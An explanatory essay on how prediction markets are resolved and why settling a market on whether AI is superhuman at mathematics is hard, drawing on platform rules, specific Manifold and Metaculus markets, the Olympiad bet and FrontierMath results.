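# How to resolve a prediction market on whether AI is superhuman at mathematics

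## How a prediction market is settled

In a prediction market, people trade shares in the answer to a question about the future. The price of a share serves as a running forecast, and the winning shares pay out at the end. Suppose the question is whether AI is superhuman at mathematics by the end of a given year. When the year ends, someone must decide whether a YES share is worth a dollar or nothing. This takes minutes after a football match, but for a claim about what machines can do, it may be the hardest part of running the market. A badly planned settlement harms the market from the first day, because traders foresee the problem and adjust what they pay for shares.

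Most prediction markets trade binary contracts, which have two outcomes. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses an example to explain why the price can be read as a probability. Suppose a YES share costs 50 cents and a trader believes the true chance is 60%. By her estimate a share pays 60 cents on average, so she expects to gain 10 cents on each one she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the price has risen too far can expect to profit by betting the other way. The price stops moving once nobody with money left to bet expects to profit from another trade, and a price of 60 cents then means roughly a 60% chance.

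A share's price only approximates the probability of the event, because money in a share is tied up until the market settles and because the traders may be few or badly informed. For any claim about AI, a more serious problem is that a share pays out when someone declares that the event happened, and that declaration can be wrong.

Platforms use different terms for the same few ideas. Resolving a market means declaring its outcome and paying the traders. The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which facts make a market resolve YES or NO, and the resolver is the person, panel or body that applies them. Expiry is the date by which the event must have happened to count, though the resolver may rule later, for example in January on something that happened in December. A market can also resolve N/A, which cancels it and undoes the trades because a stated condition failed.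 If the facts are ambiguous, a percentage resolution pays a value between NO (0%) and YES (100%).

### Who decides

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually resolves it and may use personal judgment. This allows questions that no outside body could settle, such as whether the author will enjoy the metaverse, but it also means traders are betting partly on a stranger's judgment. Manifold's guidelines let moderators overturn a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that rests on a defensible reading of the question, even a weak one. If the author is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on a reading; otherwise, they cancel the market.

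Metaculus is a forecasting site without trading. Its users submit probabilities, the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and forecasters earn scores instead of money. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions, and they distinguish between two kinds of failure that Manifold would treat the same way, by cancelling the question. A question resolves as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and the administrators annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody earns a score in either case. For a few unusually important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide how the question resolves.

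Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange where people trade with real money. Each contract names a source, such as a government agency or a sports league, and Kalshi determines the result from that source and the contract's terms, according to its *Market Outcomes*. Most markets settle within about three hours of the outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*. Under the January 2025 edition of its rulebook, when Kalshi cannot determine the outcome, it can pay both sides at the last traded price, so a YES share last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents. If that price seems unfair, an Outcome Review Committee sets the payout, and nobody can appeal. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in early 2026 Kalshi halted a market with about $21.7 million in trading volume, paid out at the last price before the death of the person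 it concerned, and on March 2 filed an amendment to write that practice into its general rules.

Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, lets anyone propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and accepts the proposal if nobody disputes it within two hours. A challenger posts an equal bond, which triggers a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of a separate crypto token called UMA vote on the question after one or two days of debate. The whole dispute takes four to six days. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the rest will vote, and the truth is the most natural answer for them to converge on.

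Usually they do meet there. The column describes one breakdown, in a market on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. A group of YES holders pressed for resolution when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee arrived with two minutes left and recommended NO, but it was too late to change the result. The company then switched its recommendation to YES, which won with 99% of the vote.

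Four platforms could therefore list a question in identical words and still offer different bets. This has happened with Kalshi and Polymarket, the two that use real money. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, discusses an event that they resolved differently.

### What loose criteria do to the price

A little algebra shows how the resolver's mistakes get into the forecast. Let P be the probability that the event happens. Let a be the chance that the resolver wrongly declares NO when it has happened, and b the chance that the resolver wrongly declares YES when it hasn't. A YES share can then pay its dollar by two routes. The event may happen and the resolver may recognize it, with probability P(1 − a), or the event may fail to happen and the resolver may declare it anyway, with probability (1 − P)b. The fair price in dollars is the sum:

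price = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b

Suppose P = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The price is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. A journalist who sees a price of 46 cents could report that traders think the event probably won't happen, even if every trader thinks it has a 60% chance of happening.

The distortion persists as evidence comes in. With these error rates, the contract trades at 70 cents when the event is certain and 10 cents when it is impossible, so news that should move the forecast by ten points moves the price by only six cents. If the platform later issues a clarification that removes all doubt about the criteria, the price jumps from 46 to 60 cents even though there is no new evidence about AI's mathematical ability.

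A reader who knew a and b could correct for this, because P equals (price − b) divided by (1 − a − b). But nobody publishes a and b, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the two error rates are swapped, so that a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the same price of 46 cents implies a probability of about 27%. The errors cancel only when Pa equals (1 − P)b, and a reader cannot tell when that is so.

Large error rates usually begin with ambiguous wording. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and gives two reasons for following the written text closely. If two diligent forecasters read a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and their combined forecast will carry little information because it averages the answers to two different questions. Disputes over wording can involve large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is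 stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent".

Precise wording doesn't bring b to zero either. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a respected research group. A few hours before resolution, the map was changed to falsely show the town as captured. Polymarket resolved YES, the supposed advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member. By the column's count, Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, and few go wrong. But the average error rate across thousands of markets on sports results and price movements is a poor guide to the error rate on a question whose central term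 has no agreed meaning.

Resolving a doubtful market as N/A cancels it and returns everyone's money. Daniel Reeves argues in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that this is often harmful. Cancellation takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and had already sold, and it can hide a swindle. For example, someone could open a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, bet heavily on YES, and, when none arrive, question whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials. If the market is then cancelled, the swindler gets back a bet that should have lost, but would have made a profit if aliens had arrived. Reeves tentatively proposes that the chance of cancellation should be the same however the underlying question turns out.

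Traders get their stakes back if a market is cancelled, so the fair price of YES is the probability of YES given that the market isn't cancelled. If cancellation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, this price equals P, the probability that the claim is true. For a claim that AI has surpassed people, cancellation is probably more likely if the claim is true. NO is easy to declare while AI is plainly worse, and disputes start only when AI is good enough to make YES plausible. Suppose P is 0.6, and the resolver cancels half the time when the claim is true and never when it is false. The market then resolves YES with probability 0.3 and NO with probability 0.4, so the fair price of YES falls from 60 cents to 0.3/0.7, or about 43 cents.

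Reeves prefers a percentage resolution for events that partly happened, in which the resolver decides that the facts amount to, say, 75% YES and pays 75 cents. This avoids an all-or-nothing ruling, but the price still depends on the resolver's judgment. If true claims pay 70 cents on average, the fair price changes as much as it would if the resolver wrongly declared NO on three in ten of them.

### An election and an ability

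Some questions take almost no judgment to resolve. Polymarket settles its short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices automatically, by comparing two readings from one data feed. Elections need slightly more judgment. Kalshi used to settle its contracts on American elections only after officials certified the result or the winner took office, which could be months after everyone knew who had won. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) added a faster route, which lets the exchange settle once four of eight named news organizations have declared a winner, provided that none of the eight contradicts them and that 48 hours pass without a retraction. Kalshi was arguing its own case to its regulator, but the record it cited is strong: the Associated Press made more than 5,000 correct calls in 2024 without a consequential error, and most major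 outlets are right well over 99.9% of the time. With an error rate of one in a thousand for both a and b, the formula gives a price of 59.98 cents for an event with a 60% chance.

Elections are easy to settle because officials have to count the votes and publish a winner. News desks are only predicting that official result. No authority keeps a register of abilities or will ever certify that AI is superhuman at mathematics, so a resolver has to infer whether it is from other evidence.

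One possible basis for settling the market is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its score is about as close to an official figure as the subject offers, but it covers only the problems in the set. Another possible basis is the solution of an open problem, a mathematical question with no known published answer. The resolver then also needs to know that the solution is right. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can help with this, and its result is more certain than most election calls. The resolver must still decide how many such proofs, on which problems and with how much human help, would count as superhuman.

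The platforms' settlement procedures suit elections better than questions about mathematical ability, because mathematicians can spend months checking one long proof. Kalshi's review committee has 24 hours to decide, and Polymarket's token holders vote over about two days. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* state that the site rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work.

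The same guidelines recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say definitely whether its criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" struggles to pass, because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. "Is AI superhuman at mathematics?" has the same trouble, because a clairvoyant who had read every proof and test score of the coming decade would still need a definition of "superhuman" to answer it.

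Metaculus advises authors to break such questions into several narrower ones. To address whether the United States will decline as a world power, for example, they might ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies, or whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency. A resolver can check each of these against a source, so a and b shrink nearly to zero for the narrow questions. But anyone who reads the price as the odds of the broad claim still faces both errors, because the narrow event may fail to occur when the broad claim is true, or occur when it is false. The resolver cannot correct these errors, because they depend on the author's choice of narrow question.

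## What "superhuman at mathematics" can mean in a contract

Daniel Reeves, who argued against cancelling markets, also runs a Manifold market on the broad claim, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* Its test is whether AI can solve any problem that fits on a piece of paper and that a team of Fields medalists could solve. (The Fields Medal is the most famous prize in mathematics.) Reeves then tries to settle the hard cases in advance with a numbered list of questions and answers. The market expires at the end of 2029. It resolves N/A if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all mental work, arrives first.

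Reeves stayed out of the trading at first because he felt clueless about the answer. Then he decided that 50% was too high and joined in, promising to explain his reasoning and to hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. The price on Manifold was 18% in mid-September 2025 and 19% at the end of October. By June 10, 2026 it was 26%, with 107 traders, according to Manifold's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*. All three prices predate the wave of AI proofs in the autumn of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the current price.

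### Reeves's rules

The comparator, meaning the person or group whose mathematical ability the AI must match, is a hypothetical team of medalists. Nobody will assemble the team, so the resolver has to guess what it could do. The guess depends on how many medalists there are, which fields they come from, and whether they have a week or ten years. It also depends on whether they may use AI, which Reeves doesn't address. If they may use the AI being judged, they can solve anything it can by asking it, so it can at best tie.

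The AI could pass the opening test with a tie, though. It only has to solve whatever the team can solve, so it would not have to prove any theorem beyond the best human mathematicians.

Each problem must fit on one sheet, but the sheet may cite any peer-reviewed paper as background. Reeves calls this limit tentative and suspects that all interesting problems fit within it. He is probably right, since one line can refer to an object that takes eighty pages to define.

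The AI also has to max out FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, along with every other mathematics benchmark and the main student competitions. Reeves has already marked one item as done, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in summer 2025. But people keep making new benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, the interviewers describe one made up entirely of problems no human has solved. A perfect score on it could require an AI much better than a team of Fields medalists, so this rule may turn a test of parity into a much harder one.

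A mistake counts against the AI only if it comes from not being brilliant enough at mathematics, rather than from tricky wording or a trick question, so the resolver has to diagnose each one. For example, one trader posted a simple puzzle about circles that OpenAI's o3 model got wrong on every attempt in 2025. That is evidence for NO only if o3 got the mathematics wrong rather than misreading the puzzle.

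The AI only has to answer questions, so it doesn't need research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth asking. In the comments, a trader who had bet heavily on NO objected that the market should resolve NO unless AI had made human mathematicians obsolete. The trader thought YES would be a stupid resolution even if an AI filled the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, with counterexamples to other people's conjectures. Reeves disagreed because the title is about problem solving. Litt's own market, Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?*, is stricter because it also covers creating definitions and making conjectures.

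Reeves requires the AI to dominate the best humans on all metrics, including cost and speed, which means doing at least as well as they do on every problem and every stated measure. An AI that solved every problem within an hour would therefore fail if it cost slightly more than a mathematician. Reeves is less strict in Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, where an artificial worker that is slower than a human can still count if it is sufficiently cheaper.

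Unreleased systems are eligible, which matters because laboratories often get their best results from models the public can't use. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. If people doubt a laboratory's claim, Reeves would discuss it with traders and delay the resolution.

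The last rule deals with AI that is better than people at some mathematics and worse at the rest. Reeves imagines a system that solves a famous open problem but regularly fails at problems amateur mathematicians can solve. He would then ask whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time, or at least the greatest raw prodigy, since taste doesn't count. The first half of this scenario has come true. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the most famous problem in mathematics was solved in November.

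Reeves changed the wording of this rule while people were trading. On Manifold in July 2025, and still in September, the AI in his example failed on problems that "human mathematicians can do". By late October he had inserted the word "amateur", so the example now describes a much stranger AI. A system that proves famous theorems but regularly fails on research problems a specialist could solve matched the old example exactly. Under the new text, it is unclear whether the greatest-of-all-time test or the opening test applies to that system, and the opening test would give NO. People who bought before the edit hold the same shares as people who bought after it. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Reeves says that changing the criteria after people have bet may be a reason to cancel a market, if every other resolution would be unfair to someone.

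### Better on which problems?

The opening test and the last rule can disagree because they use different senses of "better". To see the difference, give the AI and the comparator each a solve rate on every problem, meaning the share of attempts that succeed within an agreed time and budget. "AI is better at mathematics" then has at least four readings:

- On every problem, the AI's solve rate is at least as high as the comparator's, and on some problem it is higher. Adding the same condition for cost and speed gives the dominance that Reeves asks for.
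- On a typical problem, the AI's rate is higher. One way to make this exact is to require a higher rate on more than half of the problems.
- On average over the whole set of problems, the AI's rate is higher.
- The AI's single best achievement is greater than the comparator's.

A made-up example with four problems is enough to separate them.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | Average |
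|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Best human | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The AI does better on average, and it does better on three of the four problems, so it is also better on a typical problem. But it doesn't dominate the human, who is seven times as likely to solve problem D. The single best achievement depends on how much each problem matters, which the table doesn't show. If D is the Riemann hypothesis and the others are exercises, most mathematicians would say the human is ahead.

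Which side has the higher average also depends on the mix of problems. If a fifth problem just like D is added, the averages become 0.56 for the AI and 0.58 for the human, and the human wins. Neither side's ability has changed, and the AI still has the higher rate on three of the five problems. A contract that uses an average therefore has to fix the mix before trading starts.

The verdict also depends on elicitation, the effort spent to get a system's best performance. Suppose the AI gets twelve independent tries at problem D, each with a 10% chance of success, and Lean can pick out a correct proof. The chance that at least one try works is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, just above the human's 70%. The same AI now has the higher solve rate on all four problems. But twelve tries cost twelve times as much, so under Reeves's rule on cost and speed, the AI might gain dominance in solve rate and lose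 it in cost.

The human row could describe one person or a different specialist for each problem, and a contract that says "the best humans" could mean either. Litt points out that each benchmark problem has been solved by at least one human, while the leading models tend to solve the same problems as each other. Claiming that some human does better than the AI on each problem is therefore much weaker than claiming that a single person does better on all of them. Reeves's team of medalists is closer to a group of specialists, which makes it harder to beat than any one member.

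### The typical conjecture

Another market is explicitly about the typical problem. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* (the original omits "than") expires at the end of 2030. Its creator, a PhD student in mathematics, will judge the outcome and has promised not to bet. In April 2026, only 12 people had traded in it, and the price was 18%.

The market resolves YES if, for a typical nontrivial open conjecture, a publicly available AI working autonomously is more likely to find a solution within a year than a human mathematician working without AI. Humans may work together. A conjecture counts as nontrivial if researchers recognize it as open and a solution would plausibly merit journal publication. The market's creator also promises that it will very likely resolve NO if most research mathematicians think the statement is false.

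This removes the biggest obstacle in Reeves's opening test, since one unsolved problem can no longer prevent a YES resolution. It also gives the resolver a quantity to estimate. For example, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and announced full or partial solutions to 372, or roughly 9%.

Whether a 9% solve rate beats a human's depends on which human is used for comparison. The title refers to every human, but the criteria mention only "a human mathematician". Litt says that mathematicians specialize so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a given problem's statement. A mathematician picked at random would have almost no chance of solving such a problem in a year, so an AI could win with a solve rate of 1%. The leading specialist might do far better than 9%, but nobody knows, because most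 open conjectures have never had a year of anyone's full attention. Resolving the market requires comparing an AI's measurable record with what people would have done if they had tried, which will get harder as fewer mathematicians work without AI.

The author also excludes secret systems whose performance outsiders can't evaluate, so the internal OpenAI model behind the unit distance result might count in Reeves's market but not in this one. If laboratories keep their strongest models private, the two markets could resolve differently even when everyone agrees on what the best AI can do.

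Reeves has no rule about human help, whereas the conjecture market requires the AI to produce the core ideas and the proof without step-by-step guidance. *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) summarizes the mathematician Kyler Siegel's distinction between two types of mathematical superintelligence. In the first, AI alone beats humans alone, but humans working with AI beat both. In the second, humans add nothing. The conjecture market could resolve YES in either case, because it doesn't compare AI alone with humans using AI. A trader who takes YES to mean that mathematicians are obsolete is assuming the second type, and could win the bet even if only the first exists.

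### Jagged ability

Most of the difficulty arises because AI ability is what researchers call jagged, meaning that the same system has some skills far above human level and others far below it. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt says that the models of the time were better than he was at proving inequalities, especially if writing code helped. In algebraic geometry, his own field, they mostly looked for something close in the literature and took one or two steps beyond it. He suggests that this is because some areas have more training data and some problems suit the tools that models use. For example, a model can write a program to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but there may be no useful program to write for a conjecture about the more abstract objects of algebraic geometry.

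Litt's estimates of the models' ability are out of date. He compared the open problems that AI had solved by then to middling or easy Olympiad problems, and he predicted that AI wouldn't autonomously solve any of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the next ten years. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded a bet about AI-written papers. But his main argument is about the shape of mathematical ability, and it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

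He thinks mathematical skill has many dimensions, and that professional mathematicians differ more in where they are strong than in how strong they are overall. Some colleagues are much more capable than he is and write top papers with less effort, but he still proves theorems that they probably couldn't prove in the same time. Other mathematicians still have plenty to do alongside Maxim Kontsevich, a Fields medalist, and an AI might be like one more very strong mathematician.

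If that is right, Reeves's two standards are far apart. An AI could be the greatest mathematician in history by a wide margin and still fall short of dominance, because a team of specialists could solve some problems that it couldn't.

Litt also gives a reason to distrust the greatest-of-all-time test. The resolver has to imagine a human with the AI's abilities, but the same math problem can test different things in people and in models. A person who doesn't know the key intermediate result has to reason that it might exist and then prove it, while a model that has absorbed the literature may remember it. Litt says that any human who did as well as a model on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, yet the models weren't. His interviewer adds that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI rated higher for background knowledge and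 amount of execution, but its scores had no correlation with Epoch's creativity ratings. One might expect a person to do worse on the more creative problems too.

A resolver who imagines a person with a model's test scores will imagine someone with insight, which the model may lack. The resolver can partly avoid this mistake by reading the model's proofs. A new proof of a famous theorem is better evidence of insight than a benchmark score, because the model can't have memorized the proof.

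A jagged AI could still eventually dominate. If its rate on problem D rose from 0.1 to 0.75 while the others stayed the same, its profile would still be uneven, but it would be above the human's everywhere. A system can be much better than people at inequalities and only slightly better at algebraic geometry. Litt's argument suggests that dominance is less likely to come soon, because the AI has to pass a different specialist in each area and doesn't dominate until it has passed the last one.

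### Assuming no AGI yet

Reeves added the AGI condition because he was interested in whether AI could become superhuman at mathematics without general intelligence. He used to think that solving everything a team of Fields medalists can solve would require it, as people once thought about grandmaster chess. If AGI arrives first, he would learn nothing new about this from superhuman mathematics. The condition could realistically be met. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton argues that for several years around 2030 AI may be vastly superhuman in mathematics and still worse than people at most office jobs.

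In any market that can resolve N/A, the fair price is the probability of YES given that the market doesn't resolve N/A. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superhuman mathematics comes first (YES), a 20% chance that AGI comes first (N/A), and a 50% chance that neither arrives by expiry (NO). The fair price is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%.

The price can therefore differ from the chance that AI will be superhuman at mathematics by the end of 2029. Suppose that in June 2026, when the price was 26%, traders thought AGI had a 20% chance of coming first. They then gave superhuman mathematics a 0.26 × 0.80 chance, or about 21%, of arriving by the deadline and before AGI. But if AGI came first, it might bring superhuman mathematics with it or soon after, so the total chance by the end of 2029 could be anywhere from 21% to 41%.

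It also brings in a second contested definition. Reeves defines AGI through his other market, centrally as a "drop-in remote worker", meaning AI that employers would generally prefer to a human for work that can be done online. In 2025 he still called the definition a work in progress and asked people not to trade until he had finished it. They traded anyway, though one trader sold all their shares because the outcome would depend on judgment calls. Reeves was also considering a definition from a DeepMind paper, but had not decided whether the AI should be competent, expert or a virtuoso. Manifold's moderators have nonetheless made his market the baseline for *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which stood at 15% in May 2026.

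The market might not resolve N/A even when its rules call for it. Reeves argues against cancelling markets except under conditions that the author announces in advance, as here. But Manifold now lets only moderators and staff resolve a market N/A, and it tells authors not to create markets that rely on it. In the comments, a trader asked whether the market was conditional on no AGI, and whether it would resolve NO if AGI came without superhuman mathematics. Reeves answered "Correct" but pointed to the rule that prescribes N/A. If the market did resolve NO in that case, the fair price in the example would be 30%, not 37.5%.

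AGI and superhuman mathematics could also arrive together, for example if a laboratory announces one model that does most remote jobs and outperforms every mathematician. By the rule's text, the market should then resolve YES, because AGI didn't happen *first*. But the title includes the condition "no AGI yet", which implies N/A. If 10 of the 30 percentage points for superhuman mathematics are cases where both arrive at once, the fair price stays at 37.5% when ties resolve YES but falls to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%, when they resolve N/A.

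Ties are more likely than they sound, because neither event has an official date. A laboratory may have such a model for months before announcing it, and outsiders may need months more to check what it can do. Two events a few weeks apart would be hard to put in order. A contract with this kind of condition should specify whether each event is dated by its announcement or its confirmation, how far apart two dates must be to count as separate, and how a tie resolves.

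## Evidence from benchmarks and competitions

A test score is the easiest evidence to check, because the resolver only has to compare it with a number in the contract.

The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked forecasters for the highest score that any AI would reach by 2025 on MATH, a large set of high-school competition problems. It closed on January 1, 2025 and resolved the same day at 0.948, meaning 94.8% of answers were right. The forecasters' combined prediction was 0.95. Because the question asked for a score, nobody had to define a good mathematician or choose a passing mark to resolve it.

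This score doesn't settle whether AI is superhuman at mathematics, though. The problems were written for teenagers and had known answers. The score doesn't show whether the AI missed the other 5.2% because they were too hard or because the answer key was wrong. Showing that AI beats people would also require people to take the same test, as they do in a competition.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship for high-school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems. They write full proofs, and judges mark each one out of seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

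*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for testing machines on the Olympiad.

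Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If an AI won, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of credit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally could then shift their trust in proportion, although Christiano conceded that neither had thought about the question carefully enough to justify a big shift.

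He also gave a 4% chance to a harder feat, solving the contest's hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, or problem 3 if 6 was geometry or if 3 was combinatorics and 6 was algebra. He thought this feat was closer to what he doubted AI could do, because a contestant can sometimes win gold with four of the six problems, and some of those are nearly mechanical. Among people, winning gold correlates with the ability to solve the hardest problems, but he expected a much weaker correlation among machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest reviewed the 2015 exam and concluded that a specialized program might have scored 35 points without being close to solving problem 6.

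A Manifold user named Austin opened a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve YES if either party to the bet acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early on, a trader pushed the price from 58% to 40%, complaining that the money would be locked up for years. The rule relied on two named people instead of a definition, so traders had to guess what the two would acknowledge, and they argued about that until the end.

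Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to slightly different terms. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest, so that nobody could suspect it had seen the problems. Yudkowsky rejected this as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by a prediction that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version kept the condition that the AI be built before the contest. An AI finished in October 2025 that could solve the July problems would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Austin ruled that the deadline remained the end of 2025, because either man's word was enough to resolve the market.

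In early 2025, traders argued over whether retrospective tests should count. One wanted to run OpenAI's new o3-mini model on the 2024 contest problems and count a gold-level score, provided OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't been trained on them. Another replied that an AI built after the 2024 contest couldn't meet the condition that it be built before the contest. Christiano then said in the thread that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. This settled the question, but traders had already staked thousands in play money on their own interpretations.

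Another trader asked Austin what he would do if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold, but the laboratory had not disclosed how much computing time or how many attempts it took, and both men stayed silent. Austin thought this unlikely and said it might be best to wait for more information. Someone else asked whether the AI had to read and write in Lean, and learned that Christiano would concede either way. Manifold had also opened a version of the market in its sweepstakes currency, which users could redeem for cash, but then closed it, saying the resolution criteria were "not really good enough".

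On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Three former IMO medalists graded its proofs for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, graded by the IMO's own coordinators. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that official grading was unusual for an AI test, because the judges applied criteria they had refined over decades of marking human work.

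After OpenAI's announcement, one commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, though the market had jumped to 93%. Christiano then confirmed that he had lost, and the market resolved YES.

The settlement was convincing because Christiano, the loser, conceded it himself. He had no reason to concede too early, so the risk of a false YES was tiny. The written rule gave no such protection, because it would have let Yudkowsky, who gained from a YES, resolve the market by himself.

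The gold-medal scores were also well short of superhuman. Both systems missed problem 6, a combinatorics problem, while a few teenagers solved all six problems. Christiano's separate prediction about the hardest problem therefore held, although he lost the bet on the same contest.

The results also didn't settle a question that sounds almost identical, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). OpenAI and Google kept their systems closed, so the medal that ended the bet didn't count. The question's forecasters gave a median date of April 2026, with the middle half of their forecast running from February 2025 to March 2028. The open-source condition, which Yudkowsky had refused, makes cheating much easier to rule out, but it also makes the question partly about whether companies choose to publish their models.

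### FrontierMath from 2% to saturation

A benchmark can offer hundreds of new problems, compared with the IMO's six a year. FrontierMath, the benchmark named in Reeves's market, was meant to stay hard for a long time. Epoch AI released it on November 7, 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the best models solved under 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

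FrontierMath's original 300 problems came in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly hard undergraduate or Olympiad material, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them by doing a few weeks of research in their own field and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best score on the day of the announcement was 6.25%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the others for decades.

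Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch's later scores for two more models. The Next Web (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in September.

| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | 1 | Manifold |
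| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI |

The second version has 41 private problems in Tier 4, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%, so a contract with a 98% threshold could have resolved differently depending on whether it used the rounded figure. On September 12, 2026, 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. Every problem has now been solved by some model on at least one attempt, which is a weaker achievement than one model solving them all.

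A correct answer is also weak evidence of how the AI found it. On FrontierMath, an AI submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or formula, and earns one point or none. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone that earlier models had solved using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The answers were valid and earned full marks. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and he found the AI's solution to that one quite close to his own. Both kinds of solution get the same credit, although a resolver looking for mathematical insight would care about the difference.

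The same model did far worse when Epoch asked for full proofs of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra solved 3% of them.

### Markets on an 85% score

Markets on FrontierMath scores should be as easy to settle as the MATH question, but Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* doesn't specify a tier or version of the benchmark. It accepts any credible report, including a blog post, and sets no limit on compute. In May 2026, its traders gave 17% to "before January 1, 2027" and 49% to the year after that.

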